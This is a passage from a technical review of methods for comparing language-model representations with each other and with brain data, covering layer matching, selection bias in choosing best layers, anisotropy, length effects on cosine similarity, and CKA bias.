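Massive activations may explain part of the dip in effective rank. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first has a vector of length 2,000 while the other 99 have unrelated vectors of length 10. The first token then supplies over 99 percent of the variance, and the effective rank is about 1.03, compared with 98 without that token. The massive activation appears in an early layer and disappears near the last one, so it would produce both the fall and the later rise. It also depends little on the prompt's wording, which would fit the stability of the minimum.

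Eliasof repeated the analysis after scaling all token vectors to the same length, and 91 percent of cases still had a minimum inside the network. But Eliasof subtracted the mean before scaling. In the example, subtracting the mean gives each ordinary vector a component of length 20 along the spike's direction, twice the vector's original length, so the ordinary vectors remain very similar after scaling. A better test would be to compute the effective rank without the first token and any delimiters that have spikes.

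Whatever its cause, the dip doesn't show that the model has lost the differences between items, because effective rank describes tokens within one prompt, while a dissimilarity matrix compares prompts. Eliasof copied the hidden states of one answer option into another prompt at the most compressed layer. The copied option became the model's top choice in about one in ten cases, so the hidden states at that layer still contained information that affected the answer.

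### The same layer in two models

An analyst who compares a 12-layer model with a 44-layer one has to decide which layers to pair. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the numbers of layers, there are three common rules:

- Matching by index pairs layer $\ell$ with layer $\ell$.
- Matching by relative depth pairs layer $\ell$ with the layer nearest to $\ell L_B / L_A$.
- Matching by best score takes, from each model, the layer that does best on some test, such as predicting brain data.

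Even relative depth depends on how the analyst numbers the layers. If the embeddings are layer 0, the sixth layer of a 12-layer model is at 6/12 = 0.50. Eliasof leaves out the embeddings and puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1, so the same layer is at 5/11 = 0.45. The difference shrinks as models get deeper.

There is good evidence that relative depth predicts better than layer index which layers of different models resemble each other. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as though the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports similar stretching in transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data.

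Wolfram and Schein compared 24 models from five companies by how many of a text's ten nearest neighbours two layers share. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. In their main example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of a text's ten neighbours. By chance, two lists of ten neighbours would share about 0.05 texts on average.

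But the correspondence isn't strictly proportional. The Llama model has 32 layers and the Gemma model has 42, so matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13, not layer 20. In the same example, Llama's layer 30 shared six neighbours with Gemma's layer 40, which is close to proportional. In image models, *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) found that relative depth explains only a limited part of the variation in similarity between layers.

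### Larger models peak relatively earlier

The three rules can disagree widely when layers are judged by how well they predict brain activity. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, used recordings from electrodes on the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They fitted encoding models to predict activity at 160 electrodes from each layer of language models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters.

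Larger models generally predicted the recordings better, but their best layers came earlier relative to the model's depth. The smallest GPT-Neo model in the study has 12 layers, and its fit peaked around layer 9, about three-quarters of the way through. In the largest, which has 44 layers, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter.

| Rule | Layer of the 44-layer model paired with layer 9 of the 12-layer model |
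|---|---|
| Same index | 9 |
| Same relative depth | 33 |
| Best score | 11 or earlier for most electrodes |

Choosing the layer by index or by best score gives nearly the same result here, while choosing by relative depth gives a layer well past the peak. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models develop the relevant features in the same number of layers as smaller ones, and that the larger models' remaining layers become increasingly specialised for prediction.

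This seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models stretch the same computation over more layers. Both can be true, because a linear map between models has to predict the whole hidden state, while an encoding model uses only the part related to the recordings. That part may develop early even if the rest of the vector changes at a pace proportional to depth. The studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same pair of models.

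Each electrode's best layer is a noisy estimate, because Hong and colleagues took the highest correlation over all layers and 161 time lags. The exact layer for any one electrode is therefore uncertain, but noise doesn't explain why the best layers cluster in the first quarter of the network. Noise alone would scatter them across the network, with an average near the middle. The best layer also varied by brain region, so a single best layer for the whole brain averages over regional differences. In the smallest model, electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus, which handles earlier stages of speech processing, peaked in earlier layers than those in the inferior frontal gyrus.

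### The cost of choosing the best layer after seeing the scores

With 48 layers and 3 pooling rules, an analyst has 144 candidate scores for one model. Suppose the true neural predictivity is 0.30 for every candidate, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score would then be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so an analyst who picked it would report about 0.35.

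This also biases comparisons between models. A 12-layer model with the same three pooling rules has only 36 candidates, and the highest of 36 lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With the same true scores and errors, the reported score would be 0.34 for the shallower model and 0.35 for the deeper one.

The real inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and therefore similar errors. If every two scores have errors with correlation $\rho$, the expected excess of the highest score is

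$$2.6\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

standard deviations. With $\rho = 0.9$ that is about 0.8, and the analyst would report about 0.32 instead of 0.35. In practice, the correlation is higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, so no single value of $\rho$ is exactly right.

The measured effect of choosing a layer by its test score varies between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) found that, in networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, this raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, compared with choosing the layer on separate validation data. In 9 of 36 cases, it reversed the conclusion about whether the chosen layer was better than the output layer. In language models, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in probe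 score, a partial correlation. Retesting each chosen layer on a separate split changed the score by 4.3 percent on average and by at most 14.1 percent. The inflation may therefore be minor for a language model whose scores vary smoothly across layers, but serious when the test set is small or the scores are uneven across layers.

The problem grows when the analyst searches over pairs of layers. Two 48-layer models have 2,304 layer pairs, and the highest of that many independent scores lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed this with random numbers in place of hidden states. The highest CKA between two sets of random "layers" rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, although the two sets were unrelated.

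They correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Repeat the search and keep the highest score again.
4. Do this many times, for example 200, and find the value $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed.
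5. For a measure with a maximum of 1, report $\max\big(0, (T-\tau)/(1-\tau)\big)$.

Correcting each pair of layers separately isn't enough, because the highest of many corrected scores is still too high.

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to the claim that language and vision models become more alike as they grow. The correction reduced the correlation between the highest CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The correction also removes bias from wider hidden states, so the drop isn't due to layer selection alone. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction for the highest score over layer pairs.

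Shuffling has two limits. It tests whether the best score exceeds what unrelated data would give, but it doesn't remove the luck in choosing among layers that all have a real match. It also assumes that the items are interchangeable, which sentences from the same passage are not. For data such as Pereira2018, the analyst would need to shuffle while keeping passages together.

### Avoiding the inflation

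The most direct remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and score it on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a 32-layer model, choosing the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on the training data before running the final tests. With Pereira2018, an analyst could choose the layer on the 384-sentence experiment and report its score on the 243-sentence one. Each model's score for its chosen layer is then unbiased, even when the models have different numbers of layers, although the chosen layer may not be the best one.

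An analyst can also fix the layer before seeing any scores. This needs no extra data, but it requires a rule for matching layers across models, and the choice of rule can determine the result. Hong and colleagues' findings suggest that a layer three-quarters of the way through the network would suit a small GPT-Neo model and put the largest at a disadvantage.

Averaging the scores over all layers also avoids selecting a layer. But the average measures fit across the whole model rather than at its best layer, so a model with one excellent layer and many poor ones can score below a model that is mediocre throughout. Averaging would most lower the scores of larger models whose fit declines over a long series of late layers. A variant is to average over fixed blocks of layers.

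Plotting the score of every layer shows whether a peak is broad or comes from one layer that scored well by chance. The plot should give both layer number and relative depth, as Hong and colleagues do, because curves that line up on one scale may not line up on the other. It should also state the other settings, since the best layer can change with the amount of preceding text, and the whole profile can reverse with a different data split.

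### A case where the selection rule changed the layer

Choosing the layer on separate data prevents inflated scores, but the choice still depends on the criterion. For example, in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested whether two separate halves of the data give the same *concept direction*, measured by the cosine between the two directions. A concept direction is the average difference between a model's vectors for two contrasting kinds of text, here pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic. The tests covered four models, three languages (English, Hausa and Yoruba) and two pooling rules, for 24 combinations.

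For each combination, they used ten topics to choose the layer with the highest agreement and fifteen other topics to evaluate it. A layer was eligible only if the absolute cosine between its sentiment direction and a direction that separates long sentences from short ones was below 0.15. They also tried thresholds of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, and the eligible layer changed, appeared or disappeared in 8 of the 24 combinations.

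Without the threshold, choosing the layer by agreement alone would have selected layer 2 for Yoruba in the model AfroLlama with mean pooling. Agreement between the two halves was 0.943 at that layer, but the direction found there had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, so the agreement was almost entirely about sentence length.

The start token is a plausible cause. Said and colleagues included special tokens in the mean, and if the start token has a massive activation, its contribution to the mean shrinks as the sentence gets longer. Any average difference in length between pleased and annoyed messages would then produce a very consistent direction. This could also explain why no layer passed the 0.15 threshold for that combination, since the massive activation usually persists through most of the network. Leaving the start token out of the mean would test this explanation.

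The results also depended on which topics were used to select the layer. The same AfroLlama combination had no eligible layer in the main division of the 25 topics, but it had one in fourteen of twenty divisions. For English in the largest Gemma 4 model tested, again with mean pooling, agreement was 0.473 in the main division, while the median over all twenty was 0.717. The ranking of the languages was much more stable. Four models and twenty divisions give 80 possible comparisons of the languages for each pooling rule. With last-token vectors, 77 of these had an eligible layer for every language, and English ranked first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77. With mean pooling, 65 had an eligible layer for every language, and the same order held in 56 of them.

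## How the distance measure interacts with the response vector

Once the analyst has fixed the input string, token position, pooling rule and layer, each item has one response vector. The analyst must then choose how to measure the distance between two vectors. Cosine distance, the usual choice for text, depends only on the angle between them, and in many language models nearly all of these angles are small.

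### Anisotropy

A model's hidden states are *anisotropic* when they tend to point in a similar direction, so that even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity. Researchers usually measure anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states, which would be close to 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured it in 21 causal models, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3. At the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the models.

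Researchers initially attributed anisotropy to rare tokens, because training tends to push their vectors in one direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high average cosines even in models that read and predict only characters or bytes, and in transformers for speech and images. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested showed little anisotropy, as did two of the image transformers. Vectors leaving an untrained transformer layer had a slightly higher average cosine than those entering it. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favors sharply focused attention, which a shift shared by all the vectors helps to produce.

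The average cosine between vectors for different inputs depends on the extraction rule as well as the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last-token vectors of different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 in Pythia. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries a state forward instead of using attention. The average cosine across ten sentences on unrelated topics was 0.9999 between the final states and 0.453 between the means over tokens.

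A dissimilarity matrix can still be informative when the average cosine similarity is high, because RSA depends on the relative sizes of the distances. Cosines between 0.990 and 0.999 can be as informative as cosines between 0 and 0.9. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, tested whether such similarities are useful with a strongly anisotropic speech model. They used cosine similarity to rank 1,000 Spanish recordings by how well they matched a spoken word. Ten of the recordings contained the word, including the one the query came from. At the best layer, 55 percent of the top ten results contained it, compared with 17 percent for standard acoustic features.

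### Dimensions that dominate the cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine between random tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, a transformer, one dimension out of 768 accounted for 99.6 percent of the average. One dimension accounted for 88 percent in BERT's layer 11, and three accounted for 97 percent in GPT-2's last layer. In the older word2vec vectors, the largest share for any one dimension was 3 percent.

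A dimension with a large but constant value raises every cosine without changing which items are closest, while one whose value varies a lot between items can determine the order. To tell which was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. In the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, a few dimensions largely determined which tokens counted as similar. After one dimension was removed from XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3 percent of the variance in the originals. For GPT-2, they explained 82 percent after one dimension was removed and 23 percent after three were.

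The dominant dimensions often had little effect on what the model predicted. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted words barely changed. The mismatch between the dimensions' dominance and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. In all four models tested, the dominant dimensions responded strongly to periods, to the first position, or to both, where massive activations also occur.

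More recent models have the same problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on text vectors from 19 models, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, and scored each measure by how well it matched labels for pairs of sentences. In nine models, a single dimension held more than 1 percent of the total variance. For these models, the correlation with the labels was on average 0.053 higher with a rank-based measure than with cosine. For the other ten, the best alternative to cosine raised the correlation by only 0.001. GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with 41 percent of the variance in one dimension. Most of the split was due to training. Models trained to produce text embeddings usually spread their variance evenly, though E5-Mistral was an exception.

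Average cosine is a poor guide to which models are affected. Holmström and colleagues found an average of 0.99 in both OPT 6.7B and Qwen3 8B, but it took 3,477 directions to cover 98 percent of the variance in OPT and only 2 in Qwen3. OPT's hidden states share a large constant part and vary along many directions around it, while Qwen3's vary almost entirely along two. Subtracting the shared part should therefore help much more in OPT than in Qwen3.

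### Centering, standardising and ranking

*Centering* subtracts the mean over all items from every response vector. *Standardising* also divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the items. The two can affect the distances very differently. For example, suppose four items each have a two-dimensional response vector. The first dimension is large and varies for reasons unrelated to content, and the second contains the content.

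- A = (110, 1)
- B = (90, 1)
- C = (110, −1)
- D = (90, −1)

A and B have the same content, so a good measure should put them closest together.

| Measure | A to B (same content) | A to C (different content) | A to D (different content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 20 | 2 | 20.1 |
| Cosine distance | 0.000002 | 0.000165 | 0.000204 |
| Cosine distance after centering | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
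| Cosine distance after standardising | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The raw cosine distances are all tiny, but A is correctly closest to B. Centering reverses this because, once the shared value of 100 is removed, the variation in the first dimension is much larger than the content. Standardising gives both dimensions equal weight, so A is equally far from B and C. If the first dimension had been 100 for every item, centering would have left only the content, and the distance between A and B would have been zero.

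Centering doesn't change Euclidean distances or linear CKA, but it changes cosine distances and makes them depend on the rest of the item set. For example, adding fifty sentences about sport to a study shifts the mean, which changes the centered cosine distance between two sentences about cooking.

Centering also brings the average cosine close to zero whatever the data look like. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) gives the proof. Centered vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Expanding that square shows that the average pairwise cosine of $K$ centered vectors of equal length is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.0026 for 384 sentences. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centering lowered the average cosine between cluster centers in Pythia 160M from 0.362 to 0.002. The first number shows that the original vectors shared a direction, but the second is weak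 evidence that centering improved the comparison.

A rank-based measure replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks and correlates the ranks. A value of 2,000 in a 768-dimensional vector then counts only as the highest of 768 ranks. RSA also commonly uses a rank correlation to compare two finished dissimilarity matrices, but by then the dominant dimension has already determined the distances. Ranking the values in each vector leaves part of the shared direction in place. If some dimensions are high for every item and others low, unrelated items will have similar rankings.

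Timkey and van Schijndel compared these corrections on 1,894 English words by measuring how well the models' similarities matched human similarity ratings for pairs of words. Standardising worked best overall and improved the match in nearly every layer. Ranking improved it in every layer of every model, though often by less. Centering alone helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also had very high variance, like the first dimension in the example. Centering and then removing the seven directions with the most variance generally worked but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

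After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Some of the apparent decline in late layers may therefore come from cosine distance. Cosine distance can't account for results from trained classifiers or encoding models, which don't depend on it.

Every correction can also remove useful information. In Parupudi's nine models with concentrated variance, removing the top ten directions raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, evidently because they contained relevant information. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for search systems that compress vectors into short codes, where centering improved results for models with a high average cosine and worsened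 them for models with a low one.

Another drawback of standardising is that it gives a dimension that contains mostly noise the same weight as any other. Its effect also depends on the axes, so rotating the vectors beforehand would change the distances. A milder option is to cap extreme values. In their comparison of captions and images, Wang and colleagues limited every number to the 95th percentile of absolute values and then scaled each vector to length 1.

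### How text length raises cosine similarity

Anisotropy can also make mean-pooled vectors look more similar when texts are longer. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives this from a simple model in which texts have no content of their own. Every token vector is the same mean $\mu$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions.

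1. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. The noise in the pooled vector then has an average squared length of $\sigma^2 d/n$.
2. The squared length of the pooled vector is therefore about $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2 d/n$.
3. The noise in one text is unrelated to the noise in another, so the dot product of two pooled vectors is $\|\mu\|^2$ on average.
4. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the expected cosine for texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens:

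$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + \rho/m)(1 + \rho/n)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures the noise in one token relative to the shared mean. As either text gets longer, its pooled vector moves closer to $\mu$ and the cosine rises towards 1.

With $\|\mu\| = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 4{,}096$, $\rho$ is 40.96. The expected cosine is then 0.20 between two 10-token texts, 0.37 between a 10-token text and a 100-token text, and 0.71 between two 100-token texts. All the texts are equally meaningless, so these differences come entirely from length. In a dissimilarity matrix of such vectors, the long texts would form a tight cluster, and the short texts would be far from the long ones and from one another.

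### Tests on code, translations and captions

Mitra and Kumar looked for this effect in the claim that models that write code process other programming languages by way of Python. Other researchers had concluded this after finding that the models' vectors for programs in several languages were especially close to those for Python. Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Their measure, *Python proximity*, is how much more similar a program is to the Python solution than, on average, to the solutions in other languages. They tested how well the length ratio, which is the shorter token count divided by the longer, predicted Python proximity.

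The length ratio alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in Python proximity across four models. Syntax tree depth and token overlap added almost nothing. When Mitra and Kumar replaced cosine similarity with CKA, the variance explained by all three predictors fell from 72 to 13 percent for CodeLlama 7B, and the standardised coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. When the lengths were more equal, programs looked closer to Python with cosine similarity but less close with CKA.

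They also tested how much of the variance in the similarity scores themselves the length ratio explained, and did the same for translated sentences.

| Texts and model | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, CodeLlama 7B | 76% | under 0.1% |
| Code, CodeLlama 7B Python | 79% | under 0.1% |
| Code, CodeLlama 13B | 73% | 5% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60% | 1% |
| English and French, Mistral 7B | 23% | under 0.1% |
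| English and German, Mistral 7B | 33% | 0.6% |

The last test used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Mitra and Kumar compared 400 captions of different lengths with a single image of random noise. Caption length explained 21 percent of the variance in cosine when they used CLIP's normal caption vector, which comes from an end-of-text token. It explained less than 1 percent when they averaged over the caption's tokens. One might expect the opposite from a paper about mean pooling. Mitra and Kumar attribute the near absence of an effect with averaging to CLIP's low anisotropy, and the effect on the end-of-text token to attention.

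### Problems with the explanation

The derivation is sound for the model it assumes, but some of Mitra and Kumar's conclusions contradict it. $\rho$ falls as the shared mean grows, so a strongly anisotropic model has a small $\rho$. Yet they write that $\rho$ measures anisotropy and that the length effect grows with anisotropy. The table shows what their formula gives at three levels of anisotropy.

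| Expected cosine of two single tokens | $\rho$ | Two 10-token texts | Two 100-token texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40.96 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.005 |

The example, with a mean of length 10 and noise of length 64, is in the first row, where two random tokens have almost no similarity. By contrast, Mitra and Kumar describe real models as having a shared mean much longer than the typical noise vector. Length makes little difference when $\rho$ is close to zero, because all cosines are near 1, or when $\rho$ is very large, because all cosines are near 0. It makes the most difference at values in between.

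This doesn't invalidate the results for code, because a difference of 0.005 can account for most of the variance if the cosines hardly vary for any other reason. But the size of the effect in the example shouldn't be taken as typical of a strongly anisotropic model. The explanation for CLIP also has to change, because low anisotropy means a large $\rho$, not a small one. The formula may not apply to CLIP, since it describes two texts that share a mean, and one of CLIP's two inputs was always the same image.

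Mitra and Kumar also get the direction of the length effect wrong for Python. The Python solutions were the shortest on average, which they say inflated Python's similarity to the other languages. Under the formula, shorter texts have lower cosines. With $\rho = 1$, a 50-token Python program and a 100-token Java program have an expected cosine of 0.985, while two 100-token programs have 0.990. Length alone would make Python look like an outlier. The positive coefficient fits this, because the disadvantage shrinks as the Python program approaches the length of the others. The regressions show that length strongly affects Python's proximity, but they don't show that length makes Python appear central.

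The length ratio isn't quite the right predictor either. Two 10-token texts and two 100-token texts both have a ratio of 1, but their expected cosines in the first row of the table are very different. The ratio's effect can also change sign. In Mitra and Kumar's test with random vectors, one text had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333. For these lengths, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 when the lengths are equal and 0.79 when they are most unequal. The code models show the opposite pattern. Using both token counts as predictors would test the formula more directly.

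### Whether centering removes the length effect

In Mitra and Kumar's model, subtracting $\mu$ removes the effect on cosine because only noise remains. The noise in two texts is unrelated, so the expected cosine is zero at every length. An analyst who works with mean-pooled vectors could therefore center them instead of switching to CKA.

Centering doesn't help with Euclidean distance. The expected squared distance between two pooled vectors is

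$$\sigma^2 d\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which doesn't contain $\mu$ at all. In the example, two 10-token texts are about 28.6 apart and two 100-token texts about 9.1. Short texts will look unusually far from everything else even in a model with no anisotropy.

Real hidden states are also less simple than the model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine between comments at each length. With mean-pooled vectors from DeBERTa, a bidirectional model, the average rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. It rose more with BGE, a model trained to produce sentence embeddings, from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another sentence-embedding model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

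The DeBERTa figures agree with the direction of Mitra and Kumar's formula but not with its size. An average of 0.904 at 10 words implies 0.993 at 150, well above the observed 0.968. One likely reason is that tokens in the same comment share content, which averaging doesn't remove. If every token in a text also contains a part $z$ specific to that text, at right angles to $\mu$ and unrelated to the same part of other texts, the cosine levels off at

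$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|z\|^2}$$

instead of rising to 1.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, go further and argue that the main cause is variety within a text, not its length. They prove that if $k$ sentence vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine distance $C$, their mean has length

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C}.$$

When pooled, ten identical sentences keep the full vector length of 1, while ten unrelated ones, with $C = 1$, keep only 0.32. Pooling therefore weakens what is specific to each sentence only when the sentences differ. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changes of content within a text were a better predictor than text length of how closely vectors crowded together. Shortening comments doesn't separate the effect of text length from that of content changes, because a longer excerpt can also cover more topics.

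After Liu and Shu centered the vectors by subtracting the overall mean, DeBERTa's average cosine still varied with text length, from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Texts of every length have the same mean in the simple model, but in DeBERTa very short and very long comments each lie in their own region away from the overall mean, so two very short comments, or two very long ones, still look alike. Liu and Shu also reanalysed a well-known experiment on AI-assisted writing and found that centering and then rescaling the vectors can reverse a real effect.

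Liu and Shu recommend comparing only texts of similar length. An earlier study by Liu used the average cosine to track political discussion on Reddit and reported that conservative users' comments had become more alike after late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, while liberal users' comments had changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. These random comments reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the groups. When they computed the cosines within five length bands and averaged the results, the difference was no longer significant with any of the three models.

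An analyst could adapt the same replacement test for a dissimilarity matrix by replacing each item with an unrelated text of the same token count, recomputing the matrix and correlating it with the original. A high correlation would mean that the matrix mostly reflects length.

### CKA with few items

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA as a measure that length doesn't affect, because it involves no pooling and because, they say, it is unaffected by any invertible linear map, including a shift along $\mu$. The second reason is mistaken. The only linear maps that leave CKA unchanged are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) explain in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. A shift isn't a linear map, and it leaves CKA unchanged only because the analyst centers the tables first.

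Mitra and Kumar list as a limitation that CKA is not invariant to shifts, but this is true only when the tables are not centered. If theirs were not centered, the shared mean would have dominated both similarity matrices and pushed the scores towards 1.

Mitra and Kumar's CKA scores also measure something different from their cosines. The cosine compares the mean vectors of two texts. For CKA, they matched tokens that occur in both texts, such as a name or a bracket, and tested whether the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. Two texts can have nearly identical means but different arrangements, or the reverse. The change of sign for Python could therefore come from this difference, and not only from removing the length effect.

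With few matched tokens, CKA has a strong upward bias. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate expected score for unrelated random data. When both tables have $N$ rows and $P$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}.$$

| Number of items, with 4,096 dimensions | Expected CKA for unrelated random data |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
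| 10,000 | 0.29 |

Three random vectors in so many dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle, and any two such triangles have nearly the same similarity matrix.

Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English sentences and their French or German translations, and call the convergence nearly complete. They required only three matched tokens per pair. Many pairs probably had more, but even with ten, random data has an expected score of 0.997. A score of 0.9997 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two languages alike.

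The formula doesn't describe every case, since the average for code was 0.65 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama 13B. Hidden states that vary mainly along a few directions have a lower chance score than evenly spread noise. But they can still score high if one matched token, such as a period, has a massive activation in both texts, because that token dominates both tables and brings CKA close to 1. Shuffling the tokens of one text would show the chance level, and leaving out the token with the largest vector would show whether that token alone produced the score.

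The bias also affects comparisons with brain data. For random tables the size of the larger Pereira2018 experiment, with 384 sentences and 12,155 voxels, the expected CKA is 0.80 for a model with 768 dimensions and 0.94 for one with 4,096. Real voxels are correlated, so their chance levels will be lower, but a wider model can still score higher without resembling the brain more closely. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA's chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. The chance level for overlap between nearest neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01 for a model of any width.

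Murphy and colleagues tested the bias by comparing two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. Standard CKA barely changed when they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to another. Debiased CKA fell to zero for shuffled and random data. With the correct pairing, it showed a small positive match for fMRI and none for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head.

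Debiasing doesn't stop a few dimensions from dominating. Holmström and colleagues found that CKA between languages stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 in all 21 of their models and barely correlated with how well a model's training in English carried over to other languages (rank correlation 0.14). For the same mean-pooled vectors, a measure that correlates each dimension separately and then averages had a rank correlation of 0.84 with this transfer. A likely explanation for CKA's narrow range is that it gives most weight to the dimensions with the highest variance, while the other measure weights them all equally. Holmström and colleagues instead attribute the narrow range to the shared direction, which is less likely because centering removes any constant shift. Differences between model families account for much of the 0.84, so it doesn't show that equal weighting is better in general.

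The usual debiased estimate can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it can be arbitrarily small for two perfectly matching systems if the analyst records only a sample of each system's units. This matters little for language models, where every unit is available, but it matters for brain recordings, which always cover a small share of the neurons. Chun and colleagues propose an estimate that corrects for sampling both items and units.

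## Encoding models: matching tokens to brain measurements

An encoding model needs one set of predictors for each brain measurement, but a measurement rarely covers exactly one token. In a widely used fMRI data set, participants read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that each word appeared for half a second and the scanner took an image every 2 seconds, so each image spans four words. Electrodes on the surface of the brain can provide a measurement for every word, while the Pereira2018 data set has one for every sentence.

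A second complication in fMRI is that blood flow responds to brain activity several seconds late, and the response to one word overlaps with the responses to the words after it. The analyst therefore has to decide how to combine the tokens that belong to one scan and how to shift them in time.

### Combining the tokens in a scan

Ordinary speech runs at three or four tokens per second, so a 2-second scan covers six to eight tokens. As with a sentence, the analyst can use the last token's vector, the mean or the sum. But the scanner's timing determines the boundaries, so a chunk of text may begin or end mid-phrase. Summing also tends to produce larger vectors for fast speech, which gives the regression information about speech rate.

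Another common method, the Lanczos filter, has no sharp boundaries. It takes a weighted sum over all the tokens near a scan, with weights that depend on their distance in time. If a token is $x$ scans away, the usual three-lobed version gives it the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{\pi x}\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi x/3)}{\pi x/3} \quad \text{for } |x| < 3,$$

and zero beyond that. With one scan every 2 seconds, a token at the time of the scan has a weight of 1. A token 1 second away has 0.61, one 3 seconds away has −0.14, and anything more than 6 seconds away has none. The negative weights help to remove changes that are too fast for the scanner to follow. If the analyst doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1, fast speech gives larger vectors here too.

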